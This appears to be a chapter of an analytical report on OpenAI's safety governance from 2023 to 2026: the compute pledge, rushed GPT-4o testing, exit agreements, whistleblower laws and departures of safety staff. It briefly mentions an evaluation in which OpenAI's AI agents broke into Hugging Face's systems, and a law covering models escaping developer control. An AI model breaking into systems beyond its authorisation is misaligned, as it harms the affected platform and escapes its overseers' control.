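OpenAI gave its own interpretation two months after Kahn's article. On 22 July 2024, five senators led by Brian Schatz of Hawaii sent Altman twelve questions, the first of which was about the compute pledge. They asked whether OpenAI would honour its commitment to dedicate 20 percent of "its computing resources" to AI safety research (Office of Senator Schatz, 2024). If so, they asked what steps it was taking, and if not, what the actual percentage was.

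The senators had misstated the pledge, leaving out that it covered only compute secured by July 2023. OpenAI did not correct them when it replied before the end of the month. It said it had committed at least 20 percent of the computing resources it "had secured" to AI safety "over a multi-year period", and had always intended this for "safety efforts happening across our company, not just to a specific team". It added, "We continue to uphold this commitment." The senators had asked for the actual percentage only if the answer was no, so OpenAI could say yes without giving the number.

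Altman repeated the claim on X on 1 August. He wrote that, "as we said last july", OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% of "the computing resources" to safety efforts across the entire company, according to Engadget's *OpenAI vows to provide the US government early access* (2024). He left out the words "secured to date", which made the pledge sound like 20% of all OpenAI's computing resources.

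OpenAI has a point about the team, because its 2023 announcement said that many teams would contribute. A fair test of the pledge would have to count alignment research elsewhere in the company. If another group was using computing power on the same problem, the shortage inside the Superalignment team would not prove a breach.

But the announcement promised the compute to the problem of controlling systems much smarter than people, not to AI safety in general. OpenAI described the new team's work as "in addition to existing work" on the safety of current models such as ChatGPT and on risks like misuse, bias and disinformation. The 2024 letter put all of this work into one category and said that this had been the intention from the beginning. It also replaced the four-year period with one of no stated length.

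The broader category matters because it includes much ordinary product work. Leike told Filan in 2023 that aligning OpenAI's current models had once been half of his old team's job. After ChatGPT's success, that work had become a large project elsewhere in the company, with more than a hundred people and perhaps several hundred. Much of it was reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of a model's answers to train it to produce the kind they prefer. Leike said the method made models "a lot more commercially valuable". If OpenAI counts that training as safety, it could reach 20% largely through work it would have done anyway to sell a better chatbot.

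Some work on current models could reasonably count towards the 2023 pledge, because Leike expected his team's methods to be useful for aligning GPT-5 and regarded that as a test of whether the research was any good. But on any natural reading of the announcement, the pledge did not cover work on keeping ChatGPT from using slurs.

### Which records would settle it

Only OpenAI has the documents that could resolve the dispute. Five kinds would be enough:

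1. an inventory from July 2023 of the chips OpenAI had and the orders it had placed, with delivery dates and in a common unit, to fix what "100%" was;
2. any memo from before the announcement that explains how executives arrived at 20% and when they meant to deliver it;
3. the quarterly compute budgets from July 2023 onwards, together with the flex requests and the reasons for refusing them;
4. usage logs from the computing clusters, broken down by project and type of chip, because a budget on the oldest cluster is worth less than it looks;
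5. a list of the projects that OpenAI counts towards the pledge.

The memo would probably be the most informative. If it scheduled most of the compute for 2026 and 2027, the critics would have to withdraw much of what they have said about the first year. If no such memo exists, Murati's reported remark becomes easier to believe. The list of projects would be the easiest for OpenAI to publish, since it need not reveal how many chips the company owns. An outside auditor could check the rest and publish only a percentage.

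### Safety testing for GPT-4o

When Leike resigned, Altman and Brockman responded by describing how OpenAI would approach safety from then on. According to Kahn, their response put much more weight on testing models under development than on theoretical ways of making future models safe. They called for "rigorous testing, careful consideration at every step". OpenAI had released GPT-4o days before, and within two months its staff were complaining about how the company had tested it.

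Three people told The Washington Post, in an article published on 12 July 2024, that members of OpenAI's safety team had felt pressure to rush a new testing protocol for GPT-4o (GPT-4 Omni) to meet the May launch date set by the company's leaders. The protocol was for catastrophic risks, which OpenAI defines as those that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or severely harm or kill many people. The testing took about a week, and OpenAI had sent out invitations to a launch party before it began. "We basically failed at the process," one of the three people said. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni* summarises the Post's article.

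Other reports differ on the details. Fortune (2024) reported in October, also from unnamed sources, that staff had nine days. Senator Charles Grassley, citing the Post, wrote to Altman on 1 August that several employees had admitted that OpenAI "squeezed" and "skirted" its safety protocols. Grassley (2024) gives no example of a missing test, although "skirted" suggests that the testers left something out. His three numbered requests to Altman concern employment agreements, disclosures to federal authorities and investigations by the Securities and Exchange Commission, not GPT-4o.

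OpenAI spokeswoman Lindsey Held denied the more serious charge, saying that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. An unnamed member of the preparedness team, which ran the tests, told the Post that the team had completed all of them on a compressed timeline. This person called the approach "just not the best way to do it" and said that OpenAI was rethinking its whole method. Because this person was willing to criticize the process, their narrower claim that the team skipped no tests is fairly believable.

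GPT-4o was also tested outside that week. More than 100 external red-teamers, who between them spoke 45 languages, tested successive versions of the model from early March to late June 2024, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*. They started about two months before the release and continued for more than a month after it. Part of the model was still unreleased then, which makes the late testing look less bad. The Decoder reports that OpenAI was holding back the new voice feature until the autumn because safety tests were still under way.

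The party invitations are relevant because a safety test is useful to a company partly for its ability to stop or delay a release. If managers have already chosen the date and invited the guests, the testers know what result everyone is hoping for, and a week leaves little time to investigate anything strange. Leike had described a related worry to Filan in 2023. He imagined that a capable model was probably safe, but a few experts kept asking for another week, and commercial pressure grew with each delay. The reports describe no catastrophic ability that the testers missed in GPT-4o, and a week may have been enough for that model, but it would be less reassuring as a routine for more powerful ones.

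### Did the testing breach the White House commitments?

OpenAI probably did not break its promise on safety testing. In the White House commitments of July 2023, it had agreed to have people inside and outside the company red-team its major new models, and it did so with GPT-4o. The companies that made the commitments had not agreed on how long the tests should last or, as Ee and O'Brien had pointed out, on what to do if the results were bad. A company could therefore test for a week with the launch date already fixed and still meet the commitment.

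The commitments on testing may not have applied to GPT-4o, because they covered only models more powerful than the existing frontier, which included GPT-4. GPT-4o was faster and much better with sound and images, but whether it was more powerful overall is debatable, and the commitments did not explain how to decide. If it did count, OpenAI had also promised to publish a report on the model's abilities, limits and safety tests. The system card is such a report, but it describes red-teaming up to late June, so OpenAI must have published it well after people had started using the model. The commitments set no deadline for the report either.

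The staff who complained judged OpenAI by its own Preparedness Framework, the procedure for catastrophic risks that it had adopted in December 2023. They thought the company had failed at the process, and the preparedness team's representative partly agreed. OpenAI had written the framework and also decided whether it had followed it.

The government's response was mild. A White House spokeswoman, Robyn Patterson, told the Post that leading companies had made voluntary commitments on independent safety testing and transparency, which President Biden "expects they will meet". The Washington Examiner's *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week* noted that it was up to the companies alone to do so. Schatz and his colleagues asked OpenAI for documents showing how it planned to meet the commitments, and whether it would let government agencies test its next major model before release. Altman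 partly answered them in a post on 1 August, saying that OpenAI was working on an agreement to give the US AI Safety Institute, a government body, early access to its next model.

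## What did OpenAI's exit agreements do, and what came of their exposure?

Most of the people who told reporters about the compute shortage and the rushed testing of GPT-4o did not give their names. Some of Kahn's sources feared losing their vested equity. Since 2019, OpenAI's exit paperwork had threatened to take that equity from departing employees unless they signed a contract never to criticise the company. *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* (Piper, 2024) made this public on 17 May 2024. Piper's second report for Vox, five days later, drew on hundreds of pages of leaked documents.

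### How the agreements worked

An employee who left OpenAI went through roughly these steps:

1. On joining, employees accepted that they would have to sign a "general release" within 60 days of leaving, or lose their vested equity. A general release is usually just a promise not to sue, so few people worried about it.
2. When they left, the release turned out to be a much longer contract. It had confidentiality terms and a non-disparagement clause, which barred them from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives.
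3. The contract was itself secret, and even acknowledging that it existed was a breach.
4. They had little time to decide. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the papers expired after seven days, and OpenAI resisted requests for another week or two.
5. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity.

Companies often pay departing employees extra to keep quiet. OpenAI's contract instead listed their vested equity as the "consideration", the legal term for what someone receives in exchange for a promise, so employees were giving up the right to criticise the company in return for something they already owned. Chambord Benton-Hayes, an employment lawyer in California, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

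One former employee refused to sign and consulted a lawyer. OpenAI stopped telling him that it could cancel his equity and told him instead that he would not be able to sell it.

### Why equity gave the threat its force

OpenAI's employees often expected to earn more from equity than from salary. Because the company, valued at about $80 billion in May 2024, was private, they could not sell their shares on a stock exchange and had to wait for a tender offer, in which the company lets staff sell shares to a buyer. OpenAI controlled who could take part, so it could keep a critic from selling shares worth millions of dollars and still truthfully say that it had never cancelled anyone's equity.

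The incorporation documents of the company that held OpenAI's equity also allowed it to reduce the vested equity of anyone it dismissed to zero, "at the sole and absolute discretion of the company". A former employee therefore had reason to worry even if OpenAI withdrew one threat.

Most departing employees gave in and signed, but Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left in April 2024, refused. His vested equity was worth about $1.7 million, the vast majority of his net worth, according to a New York Times report carried by the NZ Herald, and he was prepared to lose it all. Because he had not signed, the contract's secrecy clause did not bind him, and he could confirm publicly what refusing to sign might cost. Former colleagues who had signed could not even admit the contract existed. Piper first reported that he had surrendered the equity, but OpenAI then promised not to cancel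 anyone's, so he probably lost nothing in the end, though he could not have known that when he refused.

### What did Altman know?

Altman apologised on X the day after Piper's first report. He acknowledged the provision and wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Jason Kwon, by then OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told employees that the provision dated from 2019 and that "the team did catch this ~month ago".

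The leaked documents make both statements harder to accept. Kwon had signed a separation letter that plainly told people to sign a release within 60 days if they wanted to keep their vested units. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the non-disparagement agreement. Altman had signed the incorporation documents on 10 April 2023, and all three signatures on the page were his. Vox asked how the clauses could have ended up in those documents without his knowledge, and OpenAI did not directly answer.

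Gizmodo reported that the documents suggested Altman did know about the terms. That goes further than the evidence, because chief executives sign long legal documents without reading every clause. His signature shows that he was responsible for the terms, but not that he had noticed them. Kwon has less of an excuse, because he is a lawyer and the threat in the letter he signed was easy to understand.

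The timing also counts against the company. If Kwon's "month" is right, OpenAI noticed the problem in April, around the time Kokotajlo was leaving, but announced no change until after Piper published. If Altman really didn't know about a provision that had been in use for about five years, that raises doubts about oversight at OpenAI.

### OpenAI's defence and its retreat

OpenAI's main defence was that it had never cancelled any current or former employee's vested equity and never would, whether or not they signed. Sources close to the company told Piper they understood this to be a change of policy. When she asked a spokesperson whether the policy had changed, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

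The claim may well be true, but it is a weak defence because most people signed, so OpenAI rarely had any reason to carry out the threat. The harm came from what people did to avoid losing their money.

By 22 May OpenAI had also said it was removing non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and releasing former employees from the ones they had signed, unless the clause was mutual, meaning that OpenAI had also promised not to criticise them. It did not say how many agreements were mutual. It was vaguer about tender offers. A spokesperson said former employees had always been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and "we don't expect that to change". Piper thought OpenAI should have promised not to exclude people for criticising it, rather than offering a forecast.

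Bad publicity made OpenAI abandon the practice within days, and no regulator had to step in, which a defender of voluntary governance could find somewhat reassuring. But the practice had lasted about five years, and it became public because one man was willing to risk most of what he owned.

### What the silence of former staff was worth

Unlike the other events of 2024, the exit agreements affect how to read the rest of the evidence about OpenAI. After they were exposed in May 2024, it was no longer reasonable to argue that the company was probably doing a decent job because few of the many people who had left had complained about safety.

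Suppose, for illustration, that someone leaving a careful company stays silent 90% of the time, and someone leaving a careless one stays silent 50% of the time. Silence is then 1.8 times as probable if the company is careful as if it is careless, a number statisticians call the likelihood ratio. If ten people leave, decide independently and all stay silent, the ratio is 1.8 to the tenth power, or about 357, which is strong evidence that the company is careful.

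If speaking could cost each of them a fortune, and the figures rise to 99% and 95%, the ratio falls to about 1.04 for one person and about 1.5 for all ten together. An outsider can then learn almost nothing from their silence.

Friendly farewell messages are weak evidence too, because a non-disparagement clause allows praise but forbids criticism. This reasoning removes evidence in OpenAI's favour, but it does not make silence evidence against the company, since some of the people who kept quiet surely had no complaint. The agreements also do not prove that OpenAI had safety problems to hide. A company may want to avoid bad publicity of any kind, and these terms went back to 2019, well before the disputes over ChatGPT and GPT-4.

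The agreements could have kept episodes such as the India test from the public. Kokotajlo described the test to The New York Times in June 2024. If he had signed in April 2024, he could not have criticised OpenAI over the episode without breaking the contract. A Microsoft spokesperson, Frank Shaw, denied at the time that the tests had used any OpenAI model, but Campbell's testimony later contradicted him.

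The agreements also weakened voluntary governance. The threat of reputational damage can deter a company from breaking its promises only if outsiders would find out, and OpenAI's employees were among the few people who could tell them.

### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were from OpenAI, and all four who still worked there signed anonymously. Besides doubting that companies' own governance structures were enough, they argued that whistleblower law did not help them. It mostly protects people who report crimes and other breaches of the law, and many of the risks that worried them were legal. They asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

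1. Companies would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by "hindering any vested economic benefit".
2. They would provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.
3. They would support open criticism, including in public, as long as trade secrets stayed protected.
4. They would not retaliate against people who made confidential information about risks public after other processes had failed.

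The first principle would have ruled out OpenAI's exit agreements, and its word "hindering" is broad enough to cover exclusion from tender offers as well as cancellation. OpenAI had already met part of this principle by dropping its non-disparagement clauses. On the second principle, OpenAI spokeswoman Lindsey Held pointed to an anonymous integrity hotline, but a company hotline does not give employees a route to regulators or independent experts.

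The fourth is the hardest for a company to accept, because an employee might wrongly decide that the internal process had failed and publish something dangerous. To limit that risk, the signatories agreed that staff should first use an adequate anonymous process, once one existed, and avoid releasing confidential details unnecessarily.

All four principles were requests for more voluntary commitments. Kokotajlo and his group said they doubted that self-regulation would be enough, and wanted lawmakers to act too.

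### The complaint to the SEC

Some OpenAI whistleblowers tried to use existing law by filing a complaint with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. Their lawyers wrote to its chair, Gary Gensler, on 1 July 2024. ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* reports that the letter was on behalf of "one or more anonymous and confidential" people. Senator Grassley's office shared a copy with the press.

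The complaint relied on SEC Rule 21F-17(a), which prohibits companies from impeding anyone who wants to report a possible securities violation to the agency. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Stifled Whistleblower Reports to SEC, Letter Warns* (2024), the lawyers alleged that OpenAI's agreements barred employees from making such reports and made them give up any whistleblower award, and that staff needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. Grassley asked Altman how many requests for consent OpenAI had received since 2023 and how many it had granted.

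No SEC action against OpenAI over the agreements has become public, but the agency still enforces the rule. In May 2026 it settled a case against the shoe retailer Foot Locker. About 148 departing employees had signed away their right to whistleblower awards to receive severance pay, according to the SEC's *In re Foot Locker* (2026). *SEC Foot Locker Order Underscores Continued Focus on Whistleblower Protections* (2026), a post on the law firm blog Regulatory Oversight, describes the settlement as the first of its kind under Gensler's successor, Paul Atkins, and notes that the SEC found a violation whether or not Foot Locker had ever tried to enforce the clause.

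The settlement binds nobody else, but the same reasoning would defeat OpenAI's argument that it never carried out its threats. If the whistleblowers described the agreements correctly, OpenAI's waiver of awards looks much like Foot Locker's. But the rule would not have covered most of the agreements' problems. It protects people who report securities violations to the SEC, and someone who thinks a lawful AI model is dangerous usually has no such violation to report. It also doesn't stop a company from forbidding former staff to criticise the company in a newspaper.

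### California's SB 53

California went further with SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models. Governor Newsom signed it in September 2025, a year after he vetoed SB 1047. SB 53 protects two kinds of report, which the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains.

Under SB 53, any employee of a covered developer can report a violation of the law to the authorities. The largest developers must now publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it, and may not make materially false or misleading statements about those risks. In 2024, staff who thought OpenAI had failed to follow its own testing process for GPT-4o could complain only of a breach of company procedure. Under SB 53, if that process were part of the published framework, they could take the complaint to California's attorney general.

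A narrower group, the employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, can also report a catastrophic danger when nobody has broken the law, and developers may not impose rules that stop them. The danger must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It must also come about in one of a few ways, such as a model helping to make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. Employees can report it to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. The press and the public are not on the list, and the law exempts these reports from public records requests, according to the text posted by the law firm Sidley.

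Kokotajlo would have gained little from this part of SB 53. He had lost confidence in how OpenAI would behave, which is not a specific danger of the kind the law describes, and he took his warning to the public. It also isn't clear that the law would protect a governance researcher like him.

The law improves on OpenAI's hotline by requiring the largest developers to run an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and brief the board every quarter. By the institute's count, OpenAI was the only company known to be large enough to fall under these requirements in January 2026. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue, and the employer then bears the burden of proof. But the state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, a negligible amount for a company of that size, and the law does not protect contractors. *California AI Law Created Illusion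 of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) blamed late amendments for narrowing who was eligible and weakening the safeguards.

SB 53's catastrophic-risk threshold would probably exclude concerns like those raised in a January 2026 dispute at OpenAI. The company fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI said the dismissal had nothing to do with her concerns and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies.

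Congress may yet override parts of the law. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a proposal to block state AI laws for three years.

### The federal bill

Senator Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties. The Institute for Law & AI says the controversy over OpenAI's exit paperwork helped convince lawmakers of the need for such a law. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed an amendment to the annual defence bill that contained nearly the same protections. Congress had passed neither version by late August 2026.

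The bill would protect people who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if the danger breaks no law. It sets no minimum number of deaths. Sayidali and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's July 2026 cybersecurity evaluation, in which AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. It is unclear whether current law would have protected an employee who saw the danger beforehand and told a government body, but the bill is meant to do so.

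The bill would also have weakened OpenAI's exit agreements, because a company could not enforce a non-disclosure agreement against a whistleblower or force the dispute into private arbitration. But this helps only people who have already spoken. Sayidali and colleagues cite a March 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, which found that sweeping non-disclosure agreements discourage people even when they are unenforceable, because employees don't know they are unenforceable. They want Congress to copy the SEC's rule and make it illegal to impose such agreements. Koch runs an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers, so he and his co-authors are campaigners for a stronger bill, but OpenAI's history supports them on this point, because its agreements worked for years without anyone having to enforce them.

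Unpaid outside researchers who test AI models would also have no protection. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) warn in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that employees who report violations of state AI law, including SB 53, may not be protected either.

It is also uncertain whether the bill covers the threat OpenAI actually used, which was to cancel vested equity. A court might count this as retaliation, or it might decide that shares in a private company are too hard to value. Sayidali and colleagues think adding one sentence that names equity clawbacks as unlawful retaliation would settle the matter.

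## Why did safety staff leave, and what does the closing of their teams show?

OpenAI closed its Superalignment team in May 2024 and withdrew its non-disparagement clauses the same month. People who left after the withdrawal were freer to explain why, though many still gave no reason. Researchers leave for many reasons, and a company can close a team while its members continue the same work in another department. These possibilities weaken the argument, common among critics, that the resignations and closures together show the company had stopped caring about safety.

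### The end of the Superalignment team

At the end of 2023, OpenAI had two safety groups besides Superalignment, according to *OpenAI split its trust and safety team* (2023). Safety Systems worked on releasing advanced models safely, and Preparedness assessed new models for dangers.

After Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, OpenAI moved the Superalignment team's roughly 25 members into its wider research division. Two weeks later, Aaron Holmes wrote in The Information that critics had good reason to be sceptical, because the change seemed to put more power directly under Altman. OpenAI had also just created a Safety and Security Committee to advise the board. Its four members, Altman and three other directors, made up half of that board.

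Several AI safety experts nevertheless told Holmes that OpenAI's mistake might have been separating the team from the rest of research in the first place, which could create an "us-versus-them dynamic".

### The reasons people gave

Leike protested openly. He complained on X that OpenAI had come to put "shiny products" ahead of its safety culture, and then joined Anthropic.

Kokotajlo had left a month earlier. In August he explained his reasons to Fortune in *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024). He had started thinking about leaving before the board crisis, and the removal of three directors who cared about AGI safety "sort of sealed the deal". He thought OpenAI was fairly close to building AGI and not ready for it. He also described a "chilling effect" on people who wanted to publish research about the risks, and said the communications and lobbying staff had a growing influence over what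 was fit to publish.

After leaving OpenAI, William Saunders told the Senate about the team's shortage of resources. He and Kokotajlo also wrote to the sponsor of SB 1047 that OpenAI's complaints about the bill did not seem to be in good faith.

Miles Brundage, who had worked at OpenAI for more than six years, announced in an October 2024 post that he was leaving, mainly because he wanted more independence and more freedom to publish. He accepted that a company must set some limits on publication, but wrote that "for me the constraints have become too much". He also wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading lab was ready for AGI, and that he did not think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial. Altman had commented on a draft of the post. OpenAI offered Brundage funding, computing credits and early access to models for his new work, and he had not decided whether accepting would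 compromise his independence.

Two journalists looked for motives that Brundage had not stated. Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, pointed out that his job had shrunk as OpenAI hired senior policy staff above and around him. He had just lost his economics team to the new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, and Meyer thought this might have finally prompted him to leave. Garrison Lovely, who writes The Obsolete Newsletter, suspected that Brundage was holding back criticism. Someone who still hopes to improve a company has a reason not to criticise it too harshly, because that would deter other safety-minded people from working there. Either journalist could be right, but Brundage's own explanation is enough to account for his decision.

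Rosie Campbell, who had worked closely with Brundage, left soon after him. OpenAI had broken up his AGI Readiness team, and she told colleagues in her farewell message that she no longer saw a place at the company for her kind of work. She had also been unsettled by changes over the previous year, but was glad that OpenAI had supported some unusual policy research. At the Musk trial in 2026, she testified more bluntly that she believed the company had been abandoning its commitment to safety. Musk's lawyers had called her as a witness, and hindsight may have hardened her view, but both times she gave the loss of safety teams as one reason she left.

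Many others gave no public reason. Goldman names eight more people who left in the months around Leike's resignation, including the researcher Collin Burns and the OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, but reports no complaint from any of them. Schulman went to Anthropic and, according to Meyer, wanted to focus more on safe AI. Sutskever started his own company with the same aim.

Some protests in 2024 were about issues other than safety staff or dangerous models. Suchir Balaji, a researcher who left OpenAI in August after nearly four years, told The New York Times he had concluded that the company was breaking copyright law.

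### Kokotajlo's headcount

The best-known number in this dispute comes from Kokotajlo, who told Fortune that about 30 people at OpenAI had been working on AGI safety and that about 16 of them remained by August 2024. Fortune reported the loss as "nearly half".

Goldman's article does not describe how Kokotajlo made his count. He had left in April, so for the later months he probably relied on public announcements and friends who still worked there. He also had to decide who counted as working on AGI safety, and an insider with a different definition might have started from 20 people or 50. The estimate is still believable, because the article names 12 people who left, including Kokotajlo, Saunders, Sutskever and Leike. If all 12 were among his 30, only about two of the 14 departures are unaccounted for.

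Kokotajlo's figure is narrower than many later accounts suggest, because he counted only safety staff who worked on the long-term risks of very powerful systems. By October, Meyer wrote that around half of OpenAI's "safety-focused staff" had left, and Lovely wrote that "more than half" of its AGI safety employees had. The figure also leaves out anyone OpenAI had hired since, so Kokotajlo could have given the same numbers if the company had lost 14 people and hired 14 others.

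OpenAI told Fortune that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that debate about the risks was crucial. It did not dispute the estimate or offer one of its own.

Kokotajlo did not think the people who left had coordinated their exits. He described them as "sort of individually giving up", but said he could not speak for all of them. His numbers are therefore decent evidence that many people left, but weak evidence of their reasons.

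### Turnover, better offers and disagreement

Growth alone does not explain why nearly half of one small group left OpenAI. The company grew from about 770 employees in November 2023 to about 1,700 in October 2024. Some turnover is normal during such fast growth, but a company hiring hundreds of people usually has more openings for specialists. If OpenAI had hired nobody new for the group's work, the group would have fallen from about 4% of its staff to about 1%.

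Whether 14 departures is a lot depends on how often people leave OpenAI anyway. Comparable figures for safety staff at Anthropic, Google DeepMind or Meta are hard to find. As a rough substitute, Lovely looked at four papers that Brundage co-wrote in 2019 and 2020, and found that only five of the 29 OpenAI authors were still at the company in October 2024. That means about 30% left each year. At that rate, a group of 30 would lose about six people between January and August, compared with the 14 Kokotajlo counted.

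The comparison is crude. Lovely may have counted some authors twice, and policy papers are not a random sample of OpenAI's staff. His sample also includes Dario and Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, who left to found Anthropic, reportedly after a dispute about safety, though Anthropic contests that account. Excluding people like them would lower the normal departure rate and make the 2024 losses look even more unusual. So ordinary turnover probably explains some of the departures, perhaps half, but not all.

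Better offers could explain more of the departures. Leike and Schulman joined Anthropic, and Lilian Weng, who ran Safety Systems until 2024, left to co-found Thinking Machines Lab. Investors and rival companies were competing hard for such people, and a researcher can take a better job without any quarrel with the old employer. But for an alignment researcher, a better offer may mean more computing power and influence as well as more money, and Leike had publicly complained that he lacked computing power. Kokotajlo plainly did not leave for the money, since he was prepared to give up most of his wealth to leave without signing the exit agreement.

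Some of the departures may have come from an honest disagreement about research. Goldman reports that the prominent AI researchers Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun think that the safety community exaggerates the danger to humanity and that AGI is decades away. A manager who agreed with them could reasonably spend less on long-term alignment and more on the faults of current models. Researchers also fight over research direction outside safety. Jerry Tworek, a senior researcher, clashed with chief scientist Jakub Pachocki over his scientific approach, according to *Senior staff departing OpenAI as firm prioritizes ChatGPT development*.

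Altman gave an explanation of this kind in April 2026, when he told *The New Yorker* that his "vibes" were a poor match for much of "this traditional A.I.-safety stuff", as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation*. He did not blame pay or normal turnover. His explanation doesn't imply that anyone acted in bad faith, but it means that OpenAI's chief executive disagreed with many of his safety researchers about what safety work should be, and they could either try to persuade him or leave.

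### Closures and departures in 2026

When OpenAI closed the AGI Readiness team in October 2024, Brundage arranged to hand some of its projects to a new Mission Alignment team under Joshua Achiam. OpenAI closed that team too about sixteen months later, as Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* first reported in February 2026. OpenAI moved its seven employees to other teams and made Achiam its "chief futurist". Platformer's writer discloses that his boyfriend works at Anthropic, but OpenAI confirmed the reassignments to Ropek (2026) for *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*.

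Gizmodo took Mission Alignment to be Superalignment's successor, but it was much smaller, and according to Platformer its purpose was to promote OpenAI's mission, which is a different job from technical research. Mission Alignment's closure matters more because Brundage's projects had now lost the team responsible for them twice. Each time, OpenAI could truthfully say that the people still had jobs, but it became harder for outsiders to find out who, if anyone, was continuing the work.

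In July 2026 OpenAI put its safety teams under its research leadership. Maxwell Zeff reported in Wired that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems since 2024, was leaving after the change. The safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, whose new title was vice president of research and safety, and Saachi Jain would temporarily replace Heidecke. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff in a memo that OpenAI was training and releasing models much faster, and so faced "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". According to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026), OpenAI had now placed its safety organisation under a research lead twice in less than two years.

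Achiam resigned the same week, after nine years at the company. Zeff reports no complaint from him or Heidecke. Gizmodo joked about the turnover among OpenAI's safety chiefs but acknowledged that it had no direct evidence of a sinister motive in Heidecke's case.

Commercial executives were leaving at the same time. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists chief revenue officer Denise Dresser, former chief operating officer Brad Lightcap and Altman's deputy Fidji Simo, who had been on medical leave, alongside Heidecke, Achiam and the head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar. One source called the exits an overdue clearing out of weak leaders before OpenAI sold shares to the public. Because the people responsible for sales were also leaving, that summer's safety departures look less like a purge than they would on their own.

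### Did OpenAI dissolve the Preparedness team?

In mid-August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July, just after its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Other outlets repeated the story, and it fitted what many people already believed. But an OpenAI spokesperson said, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and added that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain.

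Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) originally reported that the team had closed. Engadget later apologised, and now understands that the only change was that Dylan Scandinaro no longer led the team. According to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), the Financial Times has not withdrawn its report, but neither side disputes that senior staff in existing teams took over particular risks, such as biology and cyber. Nobody appears to have lost a job.

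The argument is therefore partly about whether several specialists who report to the head of safety still make up a Preparedness team. The public evidence does not justify counting Preparedness as a closed team in the same way as Superalignment. But the team's leadership has been unstable. OpenAI removed its first head, Aleksander Madry, in July 2024. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, later stepped down and became an intern at the company, according to Obsolete. Scandinaro held the post for less than a year.

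### Robinson's resignation and the October firings

Open protest returned in the autumn, when David Robinson, who led transparency work on the safety team, resigned and published his reasons in *The Atlantic*. He called his former colleagues smart and hard-working, but argued that OpenAI was "failing to achieve the level of care" he thought necessary as it rushed from one launch to the next. He wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, where layers of backup prevent a single mistake from becoming a disaster. OpenAI responded that it was tightening security around its research and testing, working more with outside testers and improving its monitoring of models (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*).

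Around the same time, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. It accused them of breaking clear policies on sensitive information and said the decision was "not about safety concerns or speaking out". Balesni believes the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, the outside evaluator investigating the Hugging Face break-in, although talking to METR was his job.

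OpenAI has not published its evidence, so outsiders cannot tell who is right. The fired researchers' letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, supports the critics less than the headlines did. Korbak, Wang and Balesni feared that the firings would frighten their former colleagues into silence. But they also wrote that until the week they were fired, staff could disagree openly about safety and the company encouraged them to consult outside experts. Wang and Balesni, who both joined after the departures of 2024, describe a company where serious safety work was still going on.

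### How much safety work does a closed team take with it?

OpenAI defends its reorganisations by saying that safety staff do better work alongside the people who build the models. Chen told Wired that the 2026 merger would give them "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. Brockman promised "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development", according to CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*. OpenAI has merged other small teams too. In 2025 it moved the roughly 14 researchers who shaped ChatGPT's personality into a larger group, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI reorganizes research team behind ChatGPT's personality*.

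The argument has some force, because by the time a separate team sees a model at the end of development, its colleagues have made most of the important decisions, even if the team can still find problems. But Tom's Guide's *OpenAI’s head of ethics just quit* points out that an independent team can counterbalance people whose job is to make models faster and more capable. Someone whose manager also wants the model finished may find it harder to object.

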